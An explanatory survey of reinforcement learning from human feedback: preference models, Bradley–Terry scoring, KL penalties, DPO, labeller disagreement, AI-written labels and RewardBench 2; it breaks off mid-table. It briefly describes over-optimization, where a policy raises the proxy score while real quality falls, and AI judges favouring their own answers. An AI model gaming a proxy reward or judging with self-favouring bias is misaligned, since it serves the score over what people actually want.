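# Training assistants with preference models: robustness, calibration and unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback

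## How human choices become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for turning a language model into an assistant. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second neural network, the preference model, learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a score. Further training uses this score as the reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many papers call the preference model a reward model.

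### Why choices rather than rules

A language model is first trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but the most likely continuation of a question is not always a good answer to it. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the method, calls this an objective mismatch. Many of users' aims can't be trained on directly because nobody can write down the target. The survey gives the example of humour. Most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, but they have no formula for funniness that a computer could maximize.

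Training a model to reproduce good answers written by people avoids part of the problem, and most pipelines begin this way. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish an invented fact from a poorly chosen synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones.

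Comparisons are also easier for people to provide. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on goals a person can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. They found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could score one, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the same reasoning to conversation. They expected human feedback to have the greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize, so they largely left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined and let crowdworkers judge.

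### From starting model to assistant

The process starts with a model that can already produce passable answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had contractors write example answers, then trained GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, skipped the written answers and started from a model that behaved much as it would with sample conversations in its prompt.

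This model then produces two answers to one prompt. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and one answer recommends blotting with cold water and the other a hot wash. A person picks the first. The prompt, the two answers and the record of the choice make one comparison. Some teams collect many comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had each contractor rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

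The next step is to train the preference model, which usually starts as a copy of the language model. The last layer, which predicts tokens, is replaced by one that outputs a single number as the answer's score. The model learns only to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, and the training data don't include a correct score for either.

In the last stage, the language model is trained on prompts without human labels. Researchers call the model the policy at this stage, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy produces an answer, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps to make higher-scoring answers more probable. The early papers on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. The finished policy is the assistant that people use. A team can then collect new comparisons of the improved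 policy's answers and repeat the process.

The preference model saves human labour. Christiano and colleagues noted that using human feedback directly as the reward would take far too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A network trained on a limited set of human choices can score as many answers as training requires. Bai and colleagues, for instance, ran their reinforcement learning on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model had generated.

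### What a preference score means

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a single underlying score s, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The two scales differ only in their units. One point of preference score equals about 174 Elo points, according to Bai and colleagues.

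| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scored answer | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the choice the person made. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. The larger loss comes with a stronger correction to the network.

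The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. Suppose two answers score 3.2 and 2.2. If we add 100 to both, the gap is still 1 and the predicted preference is still 73%. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two scoring functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. So if an answer to a cooking question scores 3 and an answer to a legal question scores 1, the cooking answer is not necessarily better. Teams often fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

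The Bradley–Terry model makes fairly strong assumptions about how people choose. It rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that people almost never choose the worse answer when the difference in quality is large enough, but a tired or hurried rater makes mistakes at some steady rate however easy the choice is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that a person responds at random 10% of the time.

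Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A preference model can be tested the same way. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%, so we can gather many pairs with that difference and check whether people choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time.

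A preference model can agree with people on familiar material and fail to do so elsewhere. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a model was trained. Someone who learned to drive in a warm, flat city can still apply the same habits on an icy mountain road, but those habits may not work well there. Preference models encounter such inputs during ordinary training because the policy changes as it learns and starts to produce answers unlike any in the comparisons. In this field, robustness means how well preference scores keep agreeing with people under such changes.

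### Using the scores, and holding the policy back

The simplest way to use a preference model requires no further training of the language model. Best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest preference score. Bai and colleagues most often used sixteen samples when they collected data this way. The drawback is that the model must generate n answers for every reply.

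Reinforcement learning improves the policy itself, which risks moving it too far from the starting model. The usual measure of this drift is the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting model π₀. It is the average of log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)] over answers that the trained policy produces, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a café used to serve soup on half of all days and salad on the other half, and a new cook serves soup on 90% of days and salad on the rest. The divergence of the new habit from the old is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the cook had changed nothing, about 0.69 if she served only soup, and infinite if she sometimes served a dish that the café never served before.

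The reward in training combines the two quantities. For a prompt x and an answer y, Stiennon and colleagues used

R(x, y) = s(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

which, averaged over the policy's answers, is the preference score minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the preference model learned to judge. The second reason matters because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues it too far reaches over-optimization, the stage at which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

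The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty restrains the policy. In theory, the best policy under this reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(s/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one answer to a prompt scores a point higher than another, training with β at 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the worse answer almost never appears. The values used in practice vary widely. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001. Their divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

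### Skipping the separate preference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the scores in terms of the policy. The score s(x, y) equals β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so that term cancels, leaving only the policy and the starting model in the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy can therefore learn directly from the comparisons, with the same kind of loss that would otherwise train a preference model. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO doesn't require training a separate network or generating answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains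 that the starting model in the formula restrains the policy's drift. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and on the quality of the comparisons.

### From simulated robots to present-day training

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, before it was used for language. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose between them. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, using some 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter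 model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to the wide range of requests that customers made of OpenAI's models. Their labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A month later, Bai and colleagues trained a conversational assistant on separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also examined whether the preference model's probabilities were accurate, how well it held up under optimization, and whether a system could recognize requests unlike its training data.

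Preference models are now one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical result or code that has tests, developers reward correctness directly. For open-ended tasks, some have a language model judge answers against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends heavily on the judge's quality. Two recent recipes still use a network's estimate of quality as the reward wherever no program can check the answer. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a Bradley–Terry preference model of 72 billion parameters on 82,000 pairs. They ran RLHF first, with no KL penalty, followed by several stages of training with checkable rewards. They left mathematics prompts out of the RLHF stage because including them had lowered the score on a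 competition-maths benchmark by 2% in early experiments, but RLHF on other prompts still improved the models' mathematics and coding. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the conventional preference model with the policy itself, which judges answers against rubrics. DeepSeek trained this judging by reinforcement learning too, using only a small set of human annotations. It describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but this is the developer's assessment of its own system.

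## Collecting the comparisons

A preference model learns what people want only from its comparisons, so how a team collects them can affect how the assistant behaves. The team has to decide who the labelers will be, what to ask them, which models will generate the answers, and how to handle weak preferences and ties. Bai and colleagues described these decisions in detail for the assistant they trained in 2022.

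### Anthropic's data collection in 2022

Most of the labellers were US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The rest were freelancers from Upwork, paid by the hour. Each worker chatted with a language model that gave two answers at every turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

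The team collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which later made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. The team warned workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

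In the early stage, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The team reviewed these workers by reading their conversations rather than checking their labels, guessing that people who write well and raise interesting topics also judge answers well. It also tried having workers rate one another's conversations. But workers who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the choice between answers was harder, so selecting for agreement could have removed some of the most useful people. The regular group eventually had about 30 people. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 19 were white, 20 had a degree and none was over 54.

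The answers came from three kinds of model, nearly always with 52 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The highest-scoring of several samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

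Of the 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 concern helpfulness. Nearly all the harmlessness data compare answers from the starting model, the weakest of the three sources, so the imbalance is greatest among the better answers. The team collected the later sets because a preference model needs fresh examples as the policy improves. In the online phase, Upwork freelancers could also rewrite an answer, and the team then recorded the rewrite as preferred to the original. These pairs made up less than a tenth of the online data.

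### Strength of preference and ties

The interface let workers indicate how strongly they preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues told workers to choose a button near the middle if both answers were equally good or bad, and especially if both had serious problems. The researchers then dropped comparisons with the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight. Together, these rules kept many pairs of bad answers out of the training data.

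When comparisons are weighted equally, a worker who found one answer far better contributes the same training item as a worker who found it somewhat better. The preference model can still learn that some gaps in quality are larger than others, but only from how consistently people agree on similar pairs.

More recent datasets often keep the strength of each preference. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with a separate option for "neither response is valid". They averaged the three closest judgments and rounded the result, so a pair on which people leaned slightly in opposite directions could come out as a tie. They published the ties but didn't train on them. The strength ratings are not fully comparable across labellers. Ratings from one contractor's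 workers clustered around a clear preference for one side, while those from another's clustered around a tie. The researchers suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently, or that the second group had easier prompts.

If ties are left out of the training data, a preference model gets no examples of two answers that people considered equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for preference models, tests how models score such answers with questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are both right. A good preference model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. The model with the best overall result on the benchmark scored 81 out of 100 on these questions.

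### How far labellers agree

In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this level of agreement poor compared with earlier work. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

People with fairly clear leanings can still agree with each other only 63% of the time. Suppose every pair of answers splits labellers 75 to 25. Two labellers drawn at random both choose the popular answer with probability 0.75 × 0.75 and both choose the unpopular one with probability 0.25 × 0.25, so they agree 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 62.5% of the time. The best possible model always predicts the popular answer, so its accuracy on single labels from these people is 75%.

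The ceiling can also be lower at the same rate of agreement. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin flips. Two labellers again agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), but the best possible accuracy is also 62.5%. If labellers come from one population, an agreement rate of 62.5% is compatible with any ceiling between 62.5% and 75%.

The illustration also helps to explain why the largest preference model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. In the 75–25 case, a model that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person 75% of the time, while two random people agree only 62.5% of the time. Training on many people's labels averages out some of the individual variation. Collecting several labels for each pair has a similar effect. The majority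 of three labellers picks the popular answer 84% of the time, so the highest agreement a model can reach with the labels rises from 75% to 84%.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found that disagreement came mostly from taste and ambiguity, rather than from the carelessness that averaging would correct. Labellers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs on which everybody was nearly indifferent. When the authors sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, length was the most common, at 38% and 44%. One pair, for instance, offered 356 words and 53 words on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. About a fifth of the disagreements involved a prompt with more than one reasonable reading, and errors in the answers played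 a part in only 14% and 24%. The sorting required judgment, and the authors agreed with one another only moderately.

The preference models they trained favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided labellers as on pairs where people agreed. One model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average 66% chance of being preferred even when most labellers had called the pair a tie, compared with 79% on pairs with high agreement.

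### One score for people who want different things

A preference model gives each answer a single score, even when labellers' tastes conflict. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treated these differences as hidden context, their term for anything that affects a choice but that the model can't see, such as who the labeller was. They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a labeller prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common.

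In an invented example, labellers compare three answers, one brief, one detailed and one rambling. Sixty per cent of them like brevity and rank the answers in that order. The other 40% like length and rank them detailed, rambling, brief. The brief answer beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The detailed answer beats the brief one 40% of the time and always beats the rambling one, so its count is 0.7. The detailed answer therefore gets the highest score, although most labellers prefer the brief one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices puts the detailed answer about 0.3 points ahead of the brief one, which implies that 58% of labellers prefer it, when only 40% do.

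If we remove the rambling answer from the data, the brief answer wins. So the choice of models that write the answers can affect whose preferred answer wins. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the people who like brevity claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's count would fall to 0.4 and the brief one would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is a known property of the Borda count.

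Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. The same authors imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. As an invented example, suppose 80% of users are well-off and lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. The average gain per user is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But the labels go 80 to 20 against the grant information, so it scores about 1.4 points below the alternative. The labels would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 units to each poorer student. The authors prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. When the hidden variation is similar for every answer, however, the ordinary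 method does rank answers by average benefit.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction can be lost in the worst case. They assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If each person supplies one comparison and would pick the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99.3% of the time, the paper's formula implies that for some populations no method achieves more than about 40% of the attainable average satisfaction. The bound for RLHF is roughly twice as bad when people choose very consistently, and it can grow exponentially when a limit on KL divergence keeps the policy near its starting model. An ordinary population may lose much less.

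One response is to make the disagreement visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained preference models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, and tested them on the data from Bai and colleagues with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels mixed together. The text alone could explain 0.53 of the variation in scores for the mixture, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness separately. The models' outputs therefore revealed the mixture, even though nothing in the training data marked it. The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving, an ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for this cautious version, whose accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues later trained a similar model on every labeller's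 judgment. Its AUROC for identifying pairs that divided labellers was 0.16 higher than that of ordinary preference models. AUROC here is the probability that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one.

### Datasets in 2025 and 2026

Teams that rely on human labels now spend more effort on each one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has 40,476 samples, about a quarter as many as Anthropic collected in 2022, but more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions and experience as software engineers for code. They had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the internet but not use a language model.

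Wang and colleagues filtered the results heavily. They removed any sample a labeller marked as having no valid answer, discarded outlying judgments, and dropped the sample if the three closest judgments were still more than two points apart. The remaining labels had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Zhang and colleagues found 0.39 in an earlier NVIDIA dataset when they included every label. Labellers answered somewhat different questions for the two datasets, but this kind of filtering is bound to raise measured agreement. It also removes legitimate differences of taste along with the mistakes.

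The largest datasets are about a thousand times bigger and rely mostly on machines. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified examples in their prompts and concentrating on the kinds of pair that the current preference model got wrong. The second stage was fully automatic. One filter kept pairs whose labels agreed with the best preference model so far and sent the rest to language models to judge again. Another used a preference model trained only on human-verified data.

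In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs of answers did not improve on the initial model. But after training on about 290,000 filtered pairs, a preference model with 8 billion parameters beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. Reversing the labels on the discarded pairs and adding them back improved the results further, which suggests that many of them had the wrong answer marked as better.

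### Labels written by AI

Language models can now do the labelling much more cheaply. In a typical arrangement, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model to rate each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, gives cost as the main attraction of AI labelling, but warns that an AI judge's bias, overconfidence or trouble with unfamiliar material can distort what the assistant learns to pursue.

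*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and the human probability. Such a bias is harder to deal with than random mistakes by human labellers, which average out as more labels are collected. If an AI judge favours long answers, more of its labels will only train the preference model to favour length more reliably. Wang and colleagues point to such a bias in GPT-4, which labelled several widely used datasets and tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer judges may not share its faults.

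Liu and colleagues directly compared labels from people and language models in the first round of their process. Filtering by language models alone raised the preference model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. In a separate test, human labelling improved the score by just 0.4 points when labellers saw only the conversation and the two answers, but by 3.2 when they could also consult search engines, AI assistants and guidelines written for each pair. The results are evidence that well-equipped people label better than mid-2025 language models working alone, but they are weaker evidence about unaided people.

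Ordinary users are another possible source of cheap labels. They often know more about their own questions than a hired worker does, but nobody supervises them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes drawing the two answers from different models and tracking each user's choices over time to estimate how reliable that user's labels are and filter out the poor ones.

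## Training a preference model and testing its accuracy

After collecting comparisons, a team trains a preference model to predict which answer people chose. The model is usually judged by its accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Accuracy is easy to measure, and a model with very low accuracy is useless. But accuracy is a poor guide to which of several decently accurate models will train the best assistant.

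### From language model to preference model

A preference model can compute a score at any position in a text, but each score reflects only the text up to that position, so developers read the score at the end of the answer. Bai and colleagues added a special token there and trained the model to give its score at that token, which appeared to improve performance. The model received the whole conversation as input, but the score applied only to the final answer.

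The preference model trained in three phases. It first learned to predict ordinary text, then learned from comparisons built out of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally from the crowdworkers' choices. The second phase used public rankings that cost almost nothing, such as readers' votes on competing answers to a question, so that the model had less to learn from the scarce human labels. The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, was a tenth of its original value in the second phase and a hundredth in the third.

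That extra phase may matter less for today's stronger starting models. *Nemotron-Cascade* compared two starting models with 72 billion parameters, the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and WorldPM, which had already been trained on about 15 million varied comparisons. WorldPM was ahead early in training, but the ordinary assistant finished slightly higher, at 95.2 against 94.1 on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024.

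The choice of starting model can make a larger difference. Malik and colleagues trained preference models from several versions of the same networks and scored them on their newer benchmark, RewardBench 2. Starting from the plain text predictor Llama 3.1 8B gave at most 64.9, while starting from the assistant Meta had built from it gave 72.8. The starting models' strengths also carried over to the preference models. A preference model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, from a family known for mathematics, scored higher on the mathematics questions than one built on a Llama assistant ten times its size.

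Models trained to reason at length before answering are less suitable starting points, at least for this kind of scoring. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored only 46% on RewardBench in its reasoning mode, below the 50% expected from guessing. With that mode off, it scored 92%, still below the 93% scored by the older Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code rather than general human preferences.

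### What the loss does

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's recorded choice. It depends only on the margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the size of that slope equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice.

| Margin | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
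|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −4 | 2% | 4.02 | 0.98 |

A comparison that the model gets wrong by one point produces a correction 2.7 times as strong as one it gets right by one point. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

Disagreement among people limits how low the average loss can go. The invented labellers from the previous section split 75 to 25 on every pair. The best possible margin is then log 3, or about 1.1, which predicts exactly 75%. The loss is 0.29 on three quarters of the labels and 1.39 on the rest, for an average of 0.56. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69. On data like these, the best possible model is only 0.13 better than that, so small differences in loss can be meaningful.

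### One pass through the data or several

The loss on a comparison shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training on the same comparison again can always lower the loss by widening the margin. This happens even if the recorded choice was a mistake or most people would have chosen the other way. Memorizing comparisons like this is a form of overfitting. To limit it, Bai and colleagues trained for only one epoch (one complete pass through the training data) in each phase, and this was standard practice for years.

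Malik and colleagues tested one, two and three passes over the training data in five set-ups with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A second pass raised the average benchmark score in four of the five, by between 0.3 and 3.5 points. A third pass never improved on two. In the remaining set-up, which had the highest learning rate, each additional pass lowered the score, from 55.6 to 52.9 to 49.8. Wang and colleagues also tried training their preference models for longer, but got the best results from a single pass over 82,000 pairs. A team can't know the best number of passes in advance, but these results give little reason to try more than two.

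### What more data and larger models buy

Bai and colleagues trained seven sizes of preference model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Since each model saw every comparison only once, its accuracy partway through training also indicated what a smaller dataset would have achieved. For the helpfulness comparisons, they fitted a simple formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

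P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons should be right about 72% of the time. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm of 64. If the formula also uses the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about 1.0 percentage point, and multiplying the parameters by ten adds 0.007 × 2.30, or about 1.6 points. With base 10, both gains would be less than half as large.

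Increasing the parameters tenfold thus raises accuracy about as much as tripling the data. Either way, small gains require large increases. Going from 72% to 77% with data alone would take 28 times as many comparisons, or more than 2 million. The formula must also fail eventually, because a logarithm rises without limit, while disagreement among labellers limits accuracy.

The formula didn't describe other data as well. On comparisons between summaries, Bai and colleagues found a fairly sharp change between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, which no smooth curve would fit. They wondered whether this was related to the 6-billion-parameter model that had written the summaries. The formula also assumes that new comparisons are as good as the old ones, which was not true of the unfiltered pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

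Average accuracy can also hide weakness among the best answers. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Two good answers are harder to tell apart and usually have similar scores, and the training data contained fewer such pairs. These comparisons matter most late in training, when the policy produces mainly high-scoring answers.

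### RewardBench 2

Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures how well a model predicts the choices of one group of labellers. To compare models from different teams, researchers use shared benchmarks in which the right answer is, as far as possible, a matter of fact. In the original RewardBench, models pick the better answer in each pair, and leading models now choose correctly more than 90% of the time. Malik and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, designed RewardBench 2 to be harder.

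The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are requests that people typed to chatbots and that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. The researchers also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common language model tests, because a preference model may do well on familiar questions without being a better judge. Each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, except in the Ties domain, where questions have several right answers. On these four-answer prompts, the model gets credit only if it scores the good answer highest, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

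| Domain | Prompts | What sets the good answer apart | Score of the best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It responds appropriately to a risky request, often by refusing | 96.7 |
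| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right | 81.2 |

The domains needed different ways to establish which answer was right. Short programs checked the exact constraints. For factuality, the researchers kept only the items on which two language models agreed, discarding about 30%. They checked every mathematics question by hand because even the strongest language models of the time made marking mistakes.

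Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of the drop comes from having four answers to choose from. If a model ranked any pair correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would put the good answer above all three bad ones only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Some developers may also have tuned their models to the older test. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely for preference models that Malik and colleagues trained than for models published by others.

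The best model in their 2025 table, an 8-billion-parameter preference model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, averaged 84.1. The table includes assistants used as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but no models from 2026, so it can't show which model leads now. Small differences in the table mean little, because the average weights each domain equally and precise instruction following has only 160 prompts. If a model gets half of those right, its score in that domain has a standard error of about 4 points from chance alone.

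### Preference models that write a judgement

A scalar preference model, the kind described so far, processes an answer once and outputs a number. Alternatively, a language model can write an assessment and then a verdict, which may be a choice between answers or a mark out of ten. Hybrid models write a critique and then output a scalar score.

Writing first may have some advantages. A judge can work through a calculation before deciding whether an answer is correct, and developers can change its criteria by editing its instructions, without collecting new comparisons. But a judge that writes first is slower, because it must generate text for every answer it marks, and reinforcement learning may require marks for hundreds of thousands of answers. Marks out of ten are also coarse. Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave the same mark to several of the four answers, so a policy cannot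 learn from the differences between those answers.

The table in Malik and colleagues' paper shows that the two approaches have different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, got 89.8% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 77.6% for the leading scalar model, from Skywork. On the Focus questions, the scalar model got 98.4% and Gemini 80.5%. But Gemini is a general-purpose assistant and the Skywork model is a specialist, so the gap on mathematics could come from Gemini's greater knowledge. Measuring what the written judgement contributes would require training the same network both ways on the same data, and Malik and colleagues left such experiments to future work.

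Wang and colleagues found that after RLHF with their scalar preference model, their assistants improved on nearly every benchmark except IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows exact instructions. They suggest that the preference model rewarded qualities people generally like even when these conflicted with the instructions. They also suggest, but didn't test, that a large model that writes out its judgements might handle such constraints better.

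### Accurate scores can still train slowly

Accuracy depends only on how a preference model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of these distances through reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers that a policy produces. The variance is low if a policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score.

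They proved that the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. When the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This is because training changes an answer's probability according to how far its score lies from the average, so nearly equal scores produce almost no change. The proof also rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration.

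An invented example with three answers shows how a perfect ranking can coexist with slow learning. The scores run from −1 to 1 for both preference models:

| Answer | Chance that the policy produces it | Score from the accurate model | Score from the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 49.5% | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Poor | 1% | −1.00 | 0.00 |

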